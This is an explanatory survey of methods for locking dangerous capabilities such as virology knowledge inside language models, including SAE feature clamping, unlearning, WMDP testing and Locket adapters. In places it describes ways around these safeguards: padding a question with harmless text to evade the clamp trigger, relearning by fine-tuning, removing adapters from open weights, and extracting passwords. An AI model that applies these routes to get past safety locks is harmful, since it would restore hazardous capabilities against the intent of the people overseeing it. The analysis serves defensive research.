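# Locking Dangerous Capabilities Inside Language Models, and the Limits of Doing So

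## What does it mean to lock a capability, and where can the lock sit?

A large language model that knows virology well can help a laboratory develop vaccines and, partly for the same reasons, help someone spread a disease. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks what human antibodies recognise on the surface proteins of a virus. A vaccine designer needs the answer, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system and has split that request, which a model would probably refuse, into ordinary-looking questions. The wording is the same in both cases, so a system that looks only at the wording has to help both people or refuse both. Götting and colleagues (2025), whom Wybitul cites, found that leading models already had more tacit knowledge of virology than 94% of expert virologists.

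Researchers call such knowledge dual-use. As long as one model with one set of abilities serves everybody, the developer faces what Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe as an all-or-nothing choice. A capability lock is meant to avoid that choice by letting the operator keep the ability, restrict it for some users and lift the restriction for others, all without retraining the model. Roland and colleagues informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task, which covers answering virology questions as well as writing database queries in SQL. Wybitul notes that capabilities are hard to define and hard to trace to particular training data, so a loose definition is probably unavoidable.

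### The parts of a model

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates a score for every token that might come next. Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that stay the same from one text to the next. The model uses them to compute new numbers for each text, called activations.

Most current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Each token carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads the list and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, write the stream after layer ℓ as

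$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream from the previous layer. The attention module, Attn, brings in information from other tokens, and adding its output to the stream gives $h'_\ell$. The MLP block then processes each token of $h'_\ell$ separately, and often retrieves facts. The plus signs matter for locks because they mean that each layer only adds to the stream. An operator can therefore also add or subtract something partway through, and the later layers will compute from the altered numbers.

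Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. It overwrites the model's weights, so the old ones are lost unless someone kept a copy. Training an adapter takes fewer computing resources. The developer freezes the original weights $W$ and trains a small extra set, $\Delta W$, and the model runs on $W + \Delta W$. Removing $\Delta W$ restores the original model exactly.

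### Two meanings of "feature"

The literature on locks uses the word "feature" for two quite different things, sometimes in neighbouring papers on the same problem.

In interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside models, a feature is a pattern in the activations. Single neurons make poor features because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions, which are particular combinations of many activations. For Barez and colleagues, a feature's activation must predict the presence of a concept, and changing the feature must change the model's behaviour with regard to that concept. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude. They pushed the activations along it until the model talked only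 about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge.

In *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025), a feature is a product function, such as mathematics, SQL or text summarisation, that a chatbot provider could sell separately and withhold from customers who have not paid. The paper's term "feature-locking" does not refer to directions in the model's activations.

Internal features and capabilities are distinct, and they do not map neatly onto each other. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be its only internal representation of refusal, and a field as wide as virology presumably has many more representations. An operator who suppresses one internal feature for viruses cannot be sure of having suppressed the capability.

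### Four places for a lock, and the alternatives

An operator can lock the activations by holding chosen internal features at a fixed value while the model runs, as Farrell, Lau and Conmy did in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024). The lock can also sit in an adapter, which He et al. use to make a frozen model refuse to use a capability that the customer isn't authorised to access. Roland et al. train the model so that each restricted capability is concentrated in a removable module, which the operator can switch off. A developer can also encrypt some or all of the weights, so that the model works properly only for someone with the key.

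A weight edit, by contrast, cannot be switched off. The usual form is unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose specified knowledge. A developer who later wants the knowledge back for the vaccine laboratory needs the old weights, and then has two models to run. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose this arrangement in *The WMDP Benchmark*, with the unlearned model for ordinary users and the unrestricted one for approved researchers. This is manageable with a single restricted field, but a provider that wants to lock $N$ capabilities in every combination needs $2^N - 1$ separate models by He and colleagues' count, or 15 for four capabilities. Data filtering, which leaves the dangerous material out of the training data, is similarly expensive because every version of the model needs its own training run.

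A filter blocks dangerous material without changing the model. It is a separate classifier that checks what the user sends, or what the model is about to return. Strictly speaking, a filter is also a lock, because the operator can lift it for one user, but it sits outside the model and has to detect dangerous material on its own. Wybitul points out that providers sometimes make the classifier less capable than the model to keep answers fast, and that attackers can exploit that difference in capability.

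Some cases fit more than one of these categories. Several groups have fine-tuned models to use a capability only when the prompt contains a password. This is a lock, since typing the password lifts it, but installing it requires editing the weights. He et al. object that customers can share the password and that attackers can extract it from the weights.

### Testing a lock with proxy questions

Researchers need a test of the capability to find out whether a lock works, but a realistic public test of the ability to build biological weapons would itself be dangerous. Most use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) instead, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Li and colleagues had specialists write it at a cost of more than $200,000. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, covers topics including dual-use virology, the history of bioweapons, methods for reconstructing viruses and research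 on making pathogens more transmissible. Li and colleagues count 1,520 questions in WMDP-Bio, while Farrell and colleagues used a set of 1,273.

The questions were designed to stay well short of dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues looked for knowledge that is a precursor to, a neighbour of or a component of something hazardous, and removed anything their experts flagged as sensitive. One question, reproduced by Farrell and colleagues, asks what follows from the finding that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living close to people. The correct answer is that human activity creates selective pressure for resistance.

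There is some evidence that the proxy tracks more dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and the two models they tested scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. But the withheld questions were also multiple-choice. Li and colleagues concede that a model may do well by remembering open-access papers from its training data, and that a high score does not show an ability to combine facts into the steps of a working plan. The test also does not cover reagents, equipment or laboratory skill, though they argue that automation and outsourcing may make these less of an obstacle. So a fall in the WMDP-Bio score is evidence about how a model answers exam questions in a sensitive field, but it does not measure how much safer the world is as a result.

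The score can also overstate what a model knows, because guessing alone yields 25%. Farrell and colleagues found that gemma-2b-it, a small open model from Google, got 44.0% of the questions right. When they tested each question with its four options in all 24 possible orders, the model answered only 13.5% of the questions correctly every time.

A lock must also leave the rest of the model intact. The standard check is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of subjects from high-school history to college computer science. The ideal result is a WMDP-Bio score near 25% and an unchanged MMLU score. Li and colleagues came close with their own unlearning method on Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. WMDP-Bio fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, and MMLU only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the MMLU average hides a serious loss in virology, where the score fell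 from 52.4% to 22.9%, slightly below chance. A vaccine laboratory would care more about that drop than about the other two.

Part of the explanation lies in the texts that the method learned from. Methods of this kind need a forget set, which represents the knowledge to remove, and a retain set, on which performance should not change. For biology, Li and colleagues built the forget set from the research papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions. They also prepared a retain set of general biology papers, but their method worked better with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so they used that. Farrell and colleagues also used WikiText, as did Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) in *SAEBench*, a test suite for sparse autoencoders (the small networks that many researchers use to find internal features). Harmless virology resembles the forget set much more than it resembles Wikipedia articles,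 so little in the training data keeps a method from removing it too. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own results. The experiments in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) drew both sets from the biology texts released with WMDP, so the method had to make a finer distinction. Roland and colleagues use "forget set" and "retain set" for lists of capabilities to restrict and to preserve, rather than for texts.

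### Refusing, not expressing and not knowing

Suppose a locked model scores 26% on WMDP-Bio. It may have the knowledge but refuse to share it. It may also have the knowledge but be unable to express it, because something disrupts the computation between the stored knowledge and the answer. Or it may lack the knowledge. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. This is reasonable for an unmodified model, but the inference is much weaker for a locked one because the lock is meant to lower the score.

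Refusal is the easiest of these to spot if someone reads the output. He and colleagues train their adapters to refuse with a fixed sentence saying that the user lacks authorisation. Automatic scoring can miss a refusal. Li and colleagues take as the answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability, so a model that would have written a refusal may still score well. Scoring the written answer instead would count the same refusal as a mistake.

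Telling suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge is harder. An odd pattern of answers can hint at suppression. When Farrell and colleagues applied RMU, an unlearning method from the group behind WMDP, to gemma-2b-it, the resulting model chose option A on 62% of the questions, up from 25%. We might expect a model that had lost the knowledge to spread its guesses more evenly. Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to pick the right answer from the activations of their unlearned models, and it did only slightly better than chance. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the restricted model on a small sample of the forbidden material, about half a million tokens in their larger experiments, and measured how much of the capability came back. None of these tests is conclusive. As Barez and colleagues put it, behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot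 verify its absence, and a probe may miss knowledge that a different probe would find.

### Three levels of access

Whether suppressed knowledge is dangerous depends on what the user can do with the model. At the lowest level of access, the user can only send text and receive text back, perhaps with token probabilities. At the next level, the user can also fine-tune the model through a service by submitting training examples, while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights. At the highest level, the user has the weights and can run, inspect and retrain the model on their own machines.

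A lock that stops users with one level of access may not stop users with another. Farrell and colleagues say that their intervention leaves the knowledge in the weights, and they see a use for it only where people reach the model through an API, the interface through which a provider receives queries and returns answers. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without the intervention. They can also leave out an adapter, and He and colleagues assume that their customers can only send queries. Fine-tuning through a service falls in between, because the user can push the weights towards the forbidden material but the provider decides what to serve. Li and colleagues suggest that providers apply unlearning again after fine-tuning, before the customer can use the model. A developer can delete a removable module from any copy it hands over. Encryption is meant for the remaining case, in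 which the user already has the file containing the restricted capability.

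## How does clamping internal features suppress a capability?

Clamping suppresses a capability by holding the internal features that seem to produce it at a fixed value while the model runs. Finding the right features is hard because a model represents more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and nothing in the stream labels which combination of numbers represents a given concept, such as viruses.

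### Finding internal features with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually look for these combinations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train separately for each layer. Its encoder, $E$, turns an activation $h$ into a longer list $z$, with one entry for each internal feature. Its decoder, $D$, tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

$$z = E(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad D(z) = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

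ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either zero or positive. Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction in the residual stream, $z_i$ is the amount of that direction in the reconstruction, and $b$ is a constant.

Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. In the basic version, training only minimises

$$\lVert h - D(z)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

on activations from ordinary text. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises large entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. A feature that is active on few tokens has to stand for something fairly specific to be of any use in the reconstruction, which is why people can often put a name to it. The SAE that Farrell and colleagues trained for gemma-2b-it had about 16,000 features, with around 20 active on a typical token.

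### The clamp in numbers

Once the SAE exists, the operator chooses a set $S$ of features to suppress and a value $v$ at which to hold them. For each token, the system encodes the activation at the chosen layer, replaces the active entries in $S$ with $v$ and decodes the result. It then adds back the reconstruction residual, which is the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reproduce, and passes the sum to the next layer:

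$$h' = D(\mathrm{clamp}(z)) + (h - D(z)), \qquad z = E(h)$$

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and the SAE has only two features and no constant. Feature 1, with direction (1, 0), stands for scientific writing. Feature 2, with direction (0.6, 0.8), stands for the spread of viruses. On some token the activation is $h = (3.6, 4.3)$, and the encoder returns $z = (0.5, 5)$. The decoder rebuilds 0.5 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.5, 4.0), which leaves a residual of (0.1, 0.3).

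If the operator sets feature 2 to zero, the decoder returns (0.5, 0), and adding the residual gives $h' = (0.6, 0.3)$. If the operator holds feature 2 at −10 instead, the decoder returns (−5.5, −8.0) and $h'$ becomes (−5.4, −7.7). Zeroing removes the virus component from the activation. The negative clamp pushes the activation in the opposite direction, using a feature value that the encoder can never produce.

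Feature 1 and the residual come through unchanged in both cases. The whole operation therefore amounts to a subtraction, over those features in $S$ that are active on the token:

$$h' = h - \sum_{j \in S} (z_j - v)\, d_j$$

With $v = -10$, the system subtracts 15 units of (0.6, 0.8) from the original activation, and with $v = 0$ it subtracts 5.

Without the residual, the later layers would receive (3.5, 4.0) instead of (3.6, 4.3) even if the operator suppressed nothing. Such errors can be large in real models. When Farrell and colleagues replaced the activations of Gemma 2 2B with the SAE's reconstruction, the prediction loss rose by 0.86 in the base model and 0.89 in the chat version. If the loss is in nats, the usual unit, the model gave the correct next token less than half its former probability on (geometric) average. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) likewise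 found that using the reconstruction alone hurt performance on material they wanted to keep, even before they removed any features, so they subtract from the original activation instead.

However, adding the residual back also preserves any restricted knowledge that the SAE failed to capture, because clamping doesn't change the residual.

### Choosing which features to clamp

An SAE with 16,000 features has too many to inspect by hand, so Farrell and colleagues measured how often each feature was active on a forget set of papers related to bioweapons and on a retain set of Wikipedia articles. They discarded every feature active on more than a threshold share of the retain tokens, such as 1%. They then ranked the rest by how often they were active on the forget set and took the top 10, 20 or 50.

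This method counts how often a feature is active but ignores whether it affects the answer. Farrell and colleagues also tried using the model's gradients to estimate how much each feature raised the score of the correct option over the wrong ones. For each question, they clamped the 20 strongest candidates to check for a real effect, and dropped those that spoiled unrelated answers. Checking the prediction loss also helped, because about 3–5% of features raised it greatly without helping the model unlearn anything. Selecting features this way caused slightly fewer side effects on gemma-2b-it. But the selection uses the exam questions themselves, so it can overfit to them instead of finding features that matter across the field.

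Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, take the strength of activation into account as well. They average the square of each feature's activation over the forget set and over the retain set, and divide one by the other:

$$\mathrm{ratio}(j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[z_j^2]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[z_j^2]}$$

For biology, they keep the top 5% of features by this ratio, then take the 20 with the highest forget-set average. They also prove that, if the model's output responds linearly to a feature, the squared activation is proportional to how much the output changes when that feature is set to zero.

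The proof gives limited support to the method in practice, because Muhamed and colleagues clamp at −500 rather than at zero. As they note, the relevant quantity then becomes $(z_j + 500)^2$. A feature with activation 10 then scores only 2% higher than one with activation 5, whereas with clamping at zero it would score four times as high. Their experimental results support their selection method better. At equal clamp strengths and with the same simple trigger, it brought WMDP-Bio accuracy 8% lower on average than selection by frequency did.

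They also tried choosing features without a forget set, by searching a public catalogue of feature descriptions for "Biology" and taking 20 relevant results. Clamping these features still beat their two main baselines on WMDP-Bio. This method spares an operator from collecting dangerous papers, but features chosen for matching the word "biology" are an odd choice for a lock that is supposed to leave harmless biology intact.

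### Why setting a feature to zero is not enough

The clamping method comes from Farrell and colleagues, who began with a single feature. Feature 9163, at layer 9 of 18 in gemma-2b-it, is active on text about natural selection, mutation and adaptation. They tested it on a WMDP-Bio question about captive bats, for which the correct answer is option A, about selective pressure.

With the feature clamped to zero, the model still gave option A a probability above 0.99. Clamping it to −5 changed very little. Between −10 and −15, probability began to shift from A to C, and by about −20 the model gave C a probability above 0.99. The feature's highest activation on the WMDP-Bio text was 10.88, so the switch to C required a clamp about twice as far below zero. Accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions did not drop at any clamp value down to −30.

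Karvonen and colleagues suggest that zeroing is so weak because several features may together represent one concept. Zeroing then removes the concept's influence only if the researcher has found all of them. Clamping a few important features to strongly negative values can change the model's behaviour even if the researcher has missed others. On this account, a negative clamp overrides the knowledge without removing it.

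The model's new answer fits that explanation. Option C states that captive bats are more susceptible to infection, and we would not expect a model that had lost the relevant knowledge to choose it with near certainty. Farrell and colleagues leave open whether it is better for an intervention to destroy information or replace it with something false. The drawback of a lock that replaces it is that a vaccine researcher who triggers the clamp by accident gets a confident wrong answer, with no sign that a lock is responsible.

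It is also unclear how much the direction of the push matters. Farrell and colleagues ran a control in which the chosen biology features still triggered the intervention, but the push went along the direction of a random feature. On gemma-2-2b-it, the successor model, this suppressed far less knowledge and did more damage to general prediction, which suggests that the biology directions contribute to the suppression. On gemma-2b-it, the random directions suppressed the answers just as well. In that model, the SAE may have served mainly to detect biology text, and any large push may have been enough to derail the answer.

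Clamping one feature doesn't affect most of a field's knowledge, so Farrell and colleagues clamped several at once. Clamping 10 to 20 features could suppress a large part of the WMDP-Bio answers in gemma-2-2b-it. They compared this with RMU, the standard fine-tuning method for unlearning. For a similar drop in WMDP-Bio accuracy, clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but increased prediction loss on general web text less. They concluded that the side effects were similar to or larger than RMU's, and that either the SAEs or the intervention method would have to improve a great deal.

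### Deciding when to clamp

The original clamp acts on every token where a chosen feature is above zero, whatever the rest of the text is about. It treats a passing mention of natural selection in a history essay the same way as a question about the evolution of a pathogen. Later work has tried to reduce these side effects mainly by changing the conditions that activate the clamp.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues tested two versions in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, using layer 7 of the base model gemma-2-2b. The first, Clamp Prime, raises the trigger slightly above zero because, they report, features are seldom exactly zero. That is hard to reconcile with the purpose of a sparse autoencoder, but a higher trigger would also screen out weak activations that may be false alarms. The second, Refusal Clamp, monitors ten biology features. If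 any of them exceeds the trigger, it leaves all ten unchanged and clamps a different feature, which an automatic labelling system has associated with refusal, to −500.

Refusal Clamp's design is puzzling because it pushes the refusal feature below zero, which should make the model refuse less if the feature's label is right. Yet WMDP-Bio accuracy fell almost to chance. Most likely, a push that large disrupts the model's computation, much as the random directions did in gemma-2b-it.

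Both of these triggers work token by token, but Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), the method of Muhamed and colleagues, uses the whole text to decide whether to clamp. It calculates $\rho$, the share of tokens on which at least one of the 20 chosen features is active. For example, a 60-token question with chosen features active on 12 tokens has a $\rho$ of 20%. The threshold is the 95th percentile of $\rho$ over the retain set, so about one in 20 of the Wikipedia passages would trigger the clamp. DSG intervenes only when $\rho$ is above the threshold, and then it holds all the chosen features at −500 on every token, including those where they were inactive.

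Using a share instead of a count matters because texts differ in length. Muhamed and colleagues compared the distributions of both measures on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. With the share, Wikipedia passages were 0.38 from MMLU questions and 0.90 from WMDP-Bio questions, so a threshold set on Wikipedia text separated the two sets of questions well. With the raw count, the distances were 0.88 and 0.41, so such a threshold would have been nearly useless. But padding lowers the share, so in principle a user could bring a virology question below the threshold by surrounding it with harmless text.

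| Experiment | Method | WMDP-Bio (lower is better) | MMLU subjects (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues, all questions | Unmodified model | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| | RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| | Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| | Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |
| Muhamed and colleagues, questions the model reliably knew | Unmodified model | 100% | 100% |
| | RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
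| | Original clamp | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| | DSG | 29.6% | 99.3% |

The two experiments use different scales. Muhamed and colleagues count only the questions that the unmodified model answers correctly in all 24 orders of the options, which leaves 522 from WMDP-Bio and 305 from MMLU. Guessing yields about 25% on either scale. Khoriaty and colleagues correct for this by subtracting 25 percentage points from the accuracy before and after the change, then dividing the later figure by the earlier one. By that measure, the model keeps 6% of its WMDP-Bio performance and 88% of its MMLU performance under Refusal Clamp. Applying the same correction to the DSG figures gives 6% and 99%.

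The two conditional clamps suppress the capability about equally well, but DSG does much less damage to other capabilities. The evidence that Khoriaty and colleagues' clamps beat RMU is weak. With Clamp Prime, the model correctly answered about 21 fewer of the 1,273 WMDP-Bio questions than with RMU, but it also lost accuracy on MMLU, while RMU caused no loss there. Khoriaty and colleagues combine both effects into a single score, which is 0.82 for Refusal Clamp, 0.81 for RMU and 0.80 for Clamp Prime.

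Muhamed and colleagues have a stronger case, and an ablation supports their explanation. When they removed the text-level trigger and kept everything else, clamps stronger than −100 still suppressed the WMDP-Bio answers but also lowered MMLU accuracy, which stayed above 99% with the trigger in place. The gap between DSG and RMU was even wider on the cybersecurity questions, with DSG at 26.7% and RMU at 88.0%, though the researchers suspect that the small forget set hurt RMU.

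The MMLU scores leave out the harmless subjects closest to the restricted field, where a lock is most likely to do damage. For the biology lock, Muhamed and colleagues tested history, geography, computer science and human aging. For the cybersecurity lock, they replaced computer science with biology. They also ran a harder test on news, in which the articles to forget and the articles to keep both came from the BBC. DSG cut the model's knowledge of the forget articles by 98.5% and kept 95.8% of its performance on the others, but word-for-word reproduction of the forget articles fell by only 44%.

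If suppressing a capability depends mostly on detecting when to apply the clamp, the clamp itself may be unnecessary. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) draw roughly this conclusion in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, using a method called ARIA. They train a simple classifier on SAE features to recognise when the model is heading into forbidden material. When the classifier fires, the system answers "I don't know", which spares the user a confident wrong answer. If this reply leaks nothing, all the leakage comes from cases the classifier misses and all the lost usefulness comes from false alarms. In the test on WMDP cybersecurity questions, MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% of the original. ARIA is closer to a filter than to a clamp, except that it uses the model's own activations instead of running a separate model on the text.

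### What happens when a user fine-tunes the model

Muhamed and colleagues claim that DSG is better than unlearning methods at resisting relearning, which means fine-tuning the model on the forbidden material to bring the capability back. They argue that fine-tuning changes the weights but hardly changes the directions of the activations. They found that activations pointed almost the same way before and after fine-tuning, so an SAE trained beforehand should still recognise biology text afterwards.

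To test this, they fine-tuned several versions of Gemma 2 2B for ten passes over the WMDP-Bio test questions. The RMU model quickly regained accuracy and ended up more accurate than the ordinary model after the same fine-tuning. When they attached DSG to the ordinary model after fine-tuning, accuracy started low and rose slowly with each pass. When they attached it to the RMU model, accuracy stayed near 25% throughout.

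In a further variant, the clamp also stayed on during fine-tuning. This blocks the training signal through the clamped features, so the model has to find another route to the answers. Accuracy stayed at chance for about six passes and then began to recover. Keeping the clamp on after fine-tuning as well extended the protection to the seventh pass. The drawback was a moderate loss of MMLU accuracy in the later passes. All these results depend on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. At a tenth of the original rate, ten passes barely changed the accuracy of any version, including the RMU model.

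The claim assumes that the attacker has no direct access to the weights, a limitation that Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge for their own clamps. It still covers a customer who fine-tunes through a service, as long as the provider serves the fine-tuned model with the clamp attached.

Even at the middle level, the comparison favours DSG, because the provider in this experiment applies the clamp after the attack but doesn't repeat RMU. The WMDP team advises repeating the unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model, and a fair comparison would have done so. The attack also trained on the test questions, so the model could learn answers it had never known, and a rise in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that suppressed knowledge came back. A score near chance doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone either, since *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) reports restoring answers while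 a clamp was still active.

### The SAEBench unlearning test

These experiments each use one or a few SAEs, so they cannot show whether a poor result comes from the clamp or the SAE. The unlearning test in SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, varies the SAE but always uses Farrell and colleagues' frequency-based selection and token-level clamp.

The test covers 16 combinations of settings for each SAE, using two limits on how often a feature may be active on the retain set (0.1% and 1% of tokens), two numbers of features (10 and 20) and four clamp strengths (25, 50, 100 and 200, applied as negative values). It excludes any combination that pushes MMLU accuracy below 99% on questions the model reliably knew. The lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy among the remaining combinations determines the SAE's score.

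Taking the best of 16 is a reasonable way to rank SAEs, because a poor choice of settings won't hide a good SAE. But it overestimates how well a lock would perform, because the same questions are used to pick the settings and to report the result. Muhamed and colleagues used the same rule to choose settings for both DSG and its competitors. They tried 48 combinations for DSG, fewer than for its two strongest competitors, the original clamp (150) and RMU (280).

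Testing only questions the model reliably answers correctly is meant to exclude lucky guesses, but it doesn't exclude exam technique. Farrell and colleagues found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the WMDP-Bio questions. They also found that gemma-2b-it answered 172 questions correctly regardless of the order of the options, and that it still did so for 39 of them when they removed the question and left only the options. To make the model fail those 39, a clamp has to disrupt something other than knowledge of biology.

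### What the results depend on

How well clamping works depends heavily on the layer. Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs at three depths in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The earlier layers did best, and at the deepest layer tested in each model, the unlearning score was close to zero regardless of the number of features. One plausible reason is that the model has already retrieved the fact by that layer, so suppressing the topic there is too late.

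A more accurate SAE does not necessarily make a better lock. Among the designs that Karvonen and colleagues compared, the oldest had the worst reconstructions and lost to the others on most tests, but it did about as well on unlearning. Zehavi and colleagues have an explanation for part of this. If an activation is a sum of uncorrelated concepts, and concept $j$ accounts for an amount $E_j$ of the variation, the reconstruction error is

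$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j E_j (1 - C_j)$$

where $C_j$ is the share of concept $j$ that the SAE captures. Training therefore rewards the SAE for capturing whatever varies most. In a Qwen model, Zehavi and colleagues measured about 329 times as much variation in the main background directions as in what remained of the forget material once they had removed those directions. At that ratio, capturing one more percent of the background improves the reconstruction over three times as much as capturing the whole of the target. They call this a stylised account, and it does not rule out that an ordinary SAE finds a narrow target. But in their experiments on forgetting individual fictitious authors, features from standard SAEs damaged the material to keep almost as much as the material to forget.

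Their remedy is to train the SAE for the purpose. They rewrite each fact about an author in several ways, and reward the SAE for features that stay the same across the versions and are weak on everything else. The resulting SAE did much better than a standard one and was competitive with RMU. But with this method, an operator can't use an existing SAE to lock a new field without further training, which is one of the attractions of clamping. A broad field such as virology may not need this training, because a standard SAE benefits more from representing a topic that varies a lot.

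In DSG, raising the threshold above the 95th percentile lets more WMDP-Bio questions through, while lowering it below the 90th interferes with more harmless text. Clamp strength matters less once the trigger is selective. With 10 to 20 features, DSG gave nearly the same results at every strength from 100 to 500, but with 30 features the stronger clamps began to affect the retained subjects.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of tests on larger models. Farrell, Khoriaty, Muhamed and their respective colleagues all used models of about two billion parameters, and ARIA's two test models have 1 and 1.5 billion. Karvonen and colleagues' 9B model is the largest here to have been tested with clamping on WMDP-Bio. Researchers can also measure less in small models. Gemma 2 2B had too little knowledge for most existing unlearning tests, so SAEBench uses only WMDP-Bio.

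Work from 2026 has done little to close the gap. The closest study is *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter model that fills in a whole text over several passes instead of writing it word by word. The experiment compares directions from SAE features that are more active on cybersecurity texts than on Wikipedia articles with directions from randomly chosen features. It uses these directions in further training, so it provides only indirect evidence about clamping. One obstacle, which Khoriaty and colleagues point out, is that training an SAE and labelling its features is slow and expensive, which in practice limits the method to models that already have one. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration steered a much larger model through its internal features, but making a model talk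 about a bridge is far easier than making it lose its knowledge of one part of biology and keep the rest.

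## How can an attached adapter lock a capability for one user and not another?

A provider can keep one frozen model and decide for each user which adapters to attach to it. A customer who has not paid for mathematics gets the model with an adapter that makes it refuse mathematics questions. Someone with full permissions gets the same model with nothing attached.

Training a separate model for every set of permissions soon becomes impractical. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, consider a commercial service whose safety rules vary with each customer's location, age and preferences. Ten such rules, each on or off, would require 1,024 models. They add that some combinations would be too rare for the provider to have enough data to train a model. Giving each role its own adapter saves storage, but *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning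 in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that maintenance costs still grow with the number of roles.

Locket, which He and colleagues first posted in October 2025, uses one adapter per capability and combines them as needed, so four capabilities require four adapters instead of 15 locked models. It is meant for chatbot providers that want to sell capabilities separately, and He and colleagues set four requirements for it. The model must refuse to use capabilities the customer hasn't paid for, and its other capabilities must stay as good as before. The lock must withstand attempts to get around it, including the use of stolen or shared credentials, and keep working with several capabilities and many customers.

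### From login to answer

When a customer logs in, the service checks their profile and subscription to see which capabilities they may use. It merges the adapters for all the other capabilities into a single adapter, which it attaches to the frozen model. Suppose a service sells mathematics, SQL, text summarisation and general knowledge, and a customer has paid only for SQL. The service merges the other three adapters, so the model writes the customer's database queries as usual but refuses to solve an equation. If the customer later buys mathematics, the service replaces the merged adapter with one made from the remaining two, without any retraining.

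On a single A100 graphics processor, He and colleagues attached an adapter in about one second and detached it in 0.02 seconds. The service only needs to attach it once per session, and the wait for the first token of an answer was about three milliseconds regardless of how many adapters were attached. However, a busy service handles many customers' requests at once on the same hardware, and those customers may need different adapters. Existing serving software can configure adapters for each query, according to He and colleagues. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) lists the more complex infrastructure needed to combine adapters at serving time as one of their drawbacks.

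The design fails open, because the capability is available whenever the adapter is missing. A bug that skips the attachment step therefore gives the customer full access. Other systems use adapters to grant access. *PermDoRA* (2026), for example, combines adapters for the fields of knowledge a user is allowed to see, so a user whose adapter is missing gets less than they should. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes an unrelated system, also named LOCKET, designed to protect private data. It sends any request with a wrong key to an adapter that replaces protected names with placeholders.

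Failing open also means that the provider can never release the base model. El Feghali and colleagues object that access control through extra modules defeats the purpose of open weights if the provider has to withhold some of the parameters. With Locket, the provider has to withhold all of them, because the frozen model on its own is the unlocked version. In exchange, the provider can start from a model it already has, without first removing anything from it.

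He et al. argue that Locket is safe from stolen and shared credentials because it has no secret password. This is true of the model, but the service still recognises customers by their accounts, which people can also share. The lock is therefore only as reliable as the provider's checks on who is using each account.

### How an adapter learns to refuse

Locket uses low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter stores two thin matrices whose product, $\Delta W$, is the change to a large weight matrix. In Locket, this product has rank 64, so it responds to at most 64 independent directions in the layer's input. Each adapter adds about 1.6–1.7% to the model's parameter count, so four adapters take up less than 7% of the space of a second full model.

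The training loss has two parts. The utility loss keeps the model with the adapter close to the original on permitted tasks, for which He and colleagues use general conversations from a public dataset, UltraChat. The robustness loss trains the model to prefer a refusal to a useful answer when a request needs the locked capability. It is harder to satisfy than ordinary refusal training because the model must still refuse when something disturbs its activations. For a locked request $x$, the adapter learns to minimise

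$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}(x, \delta)$$

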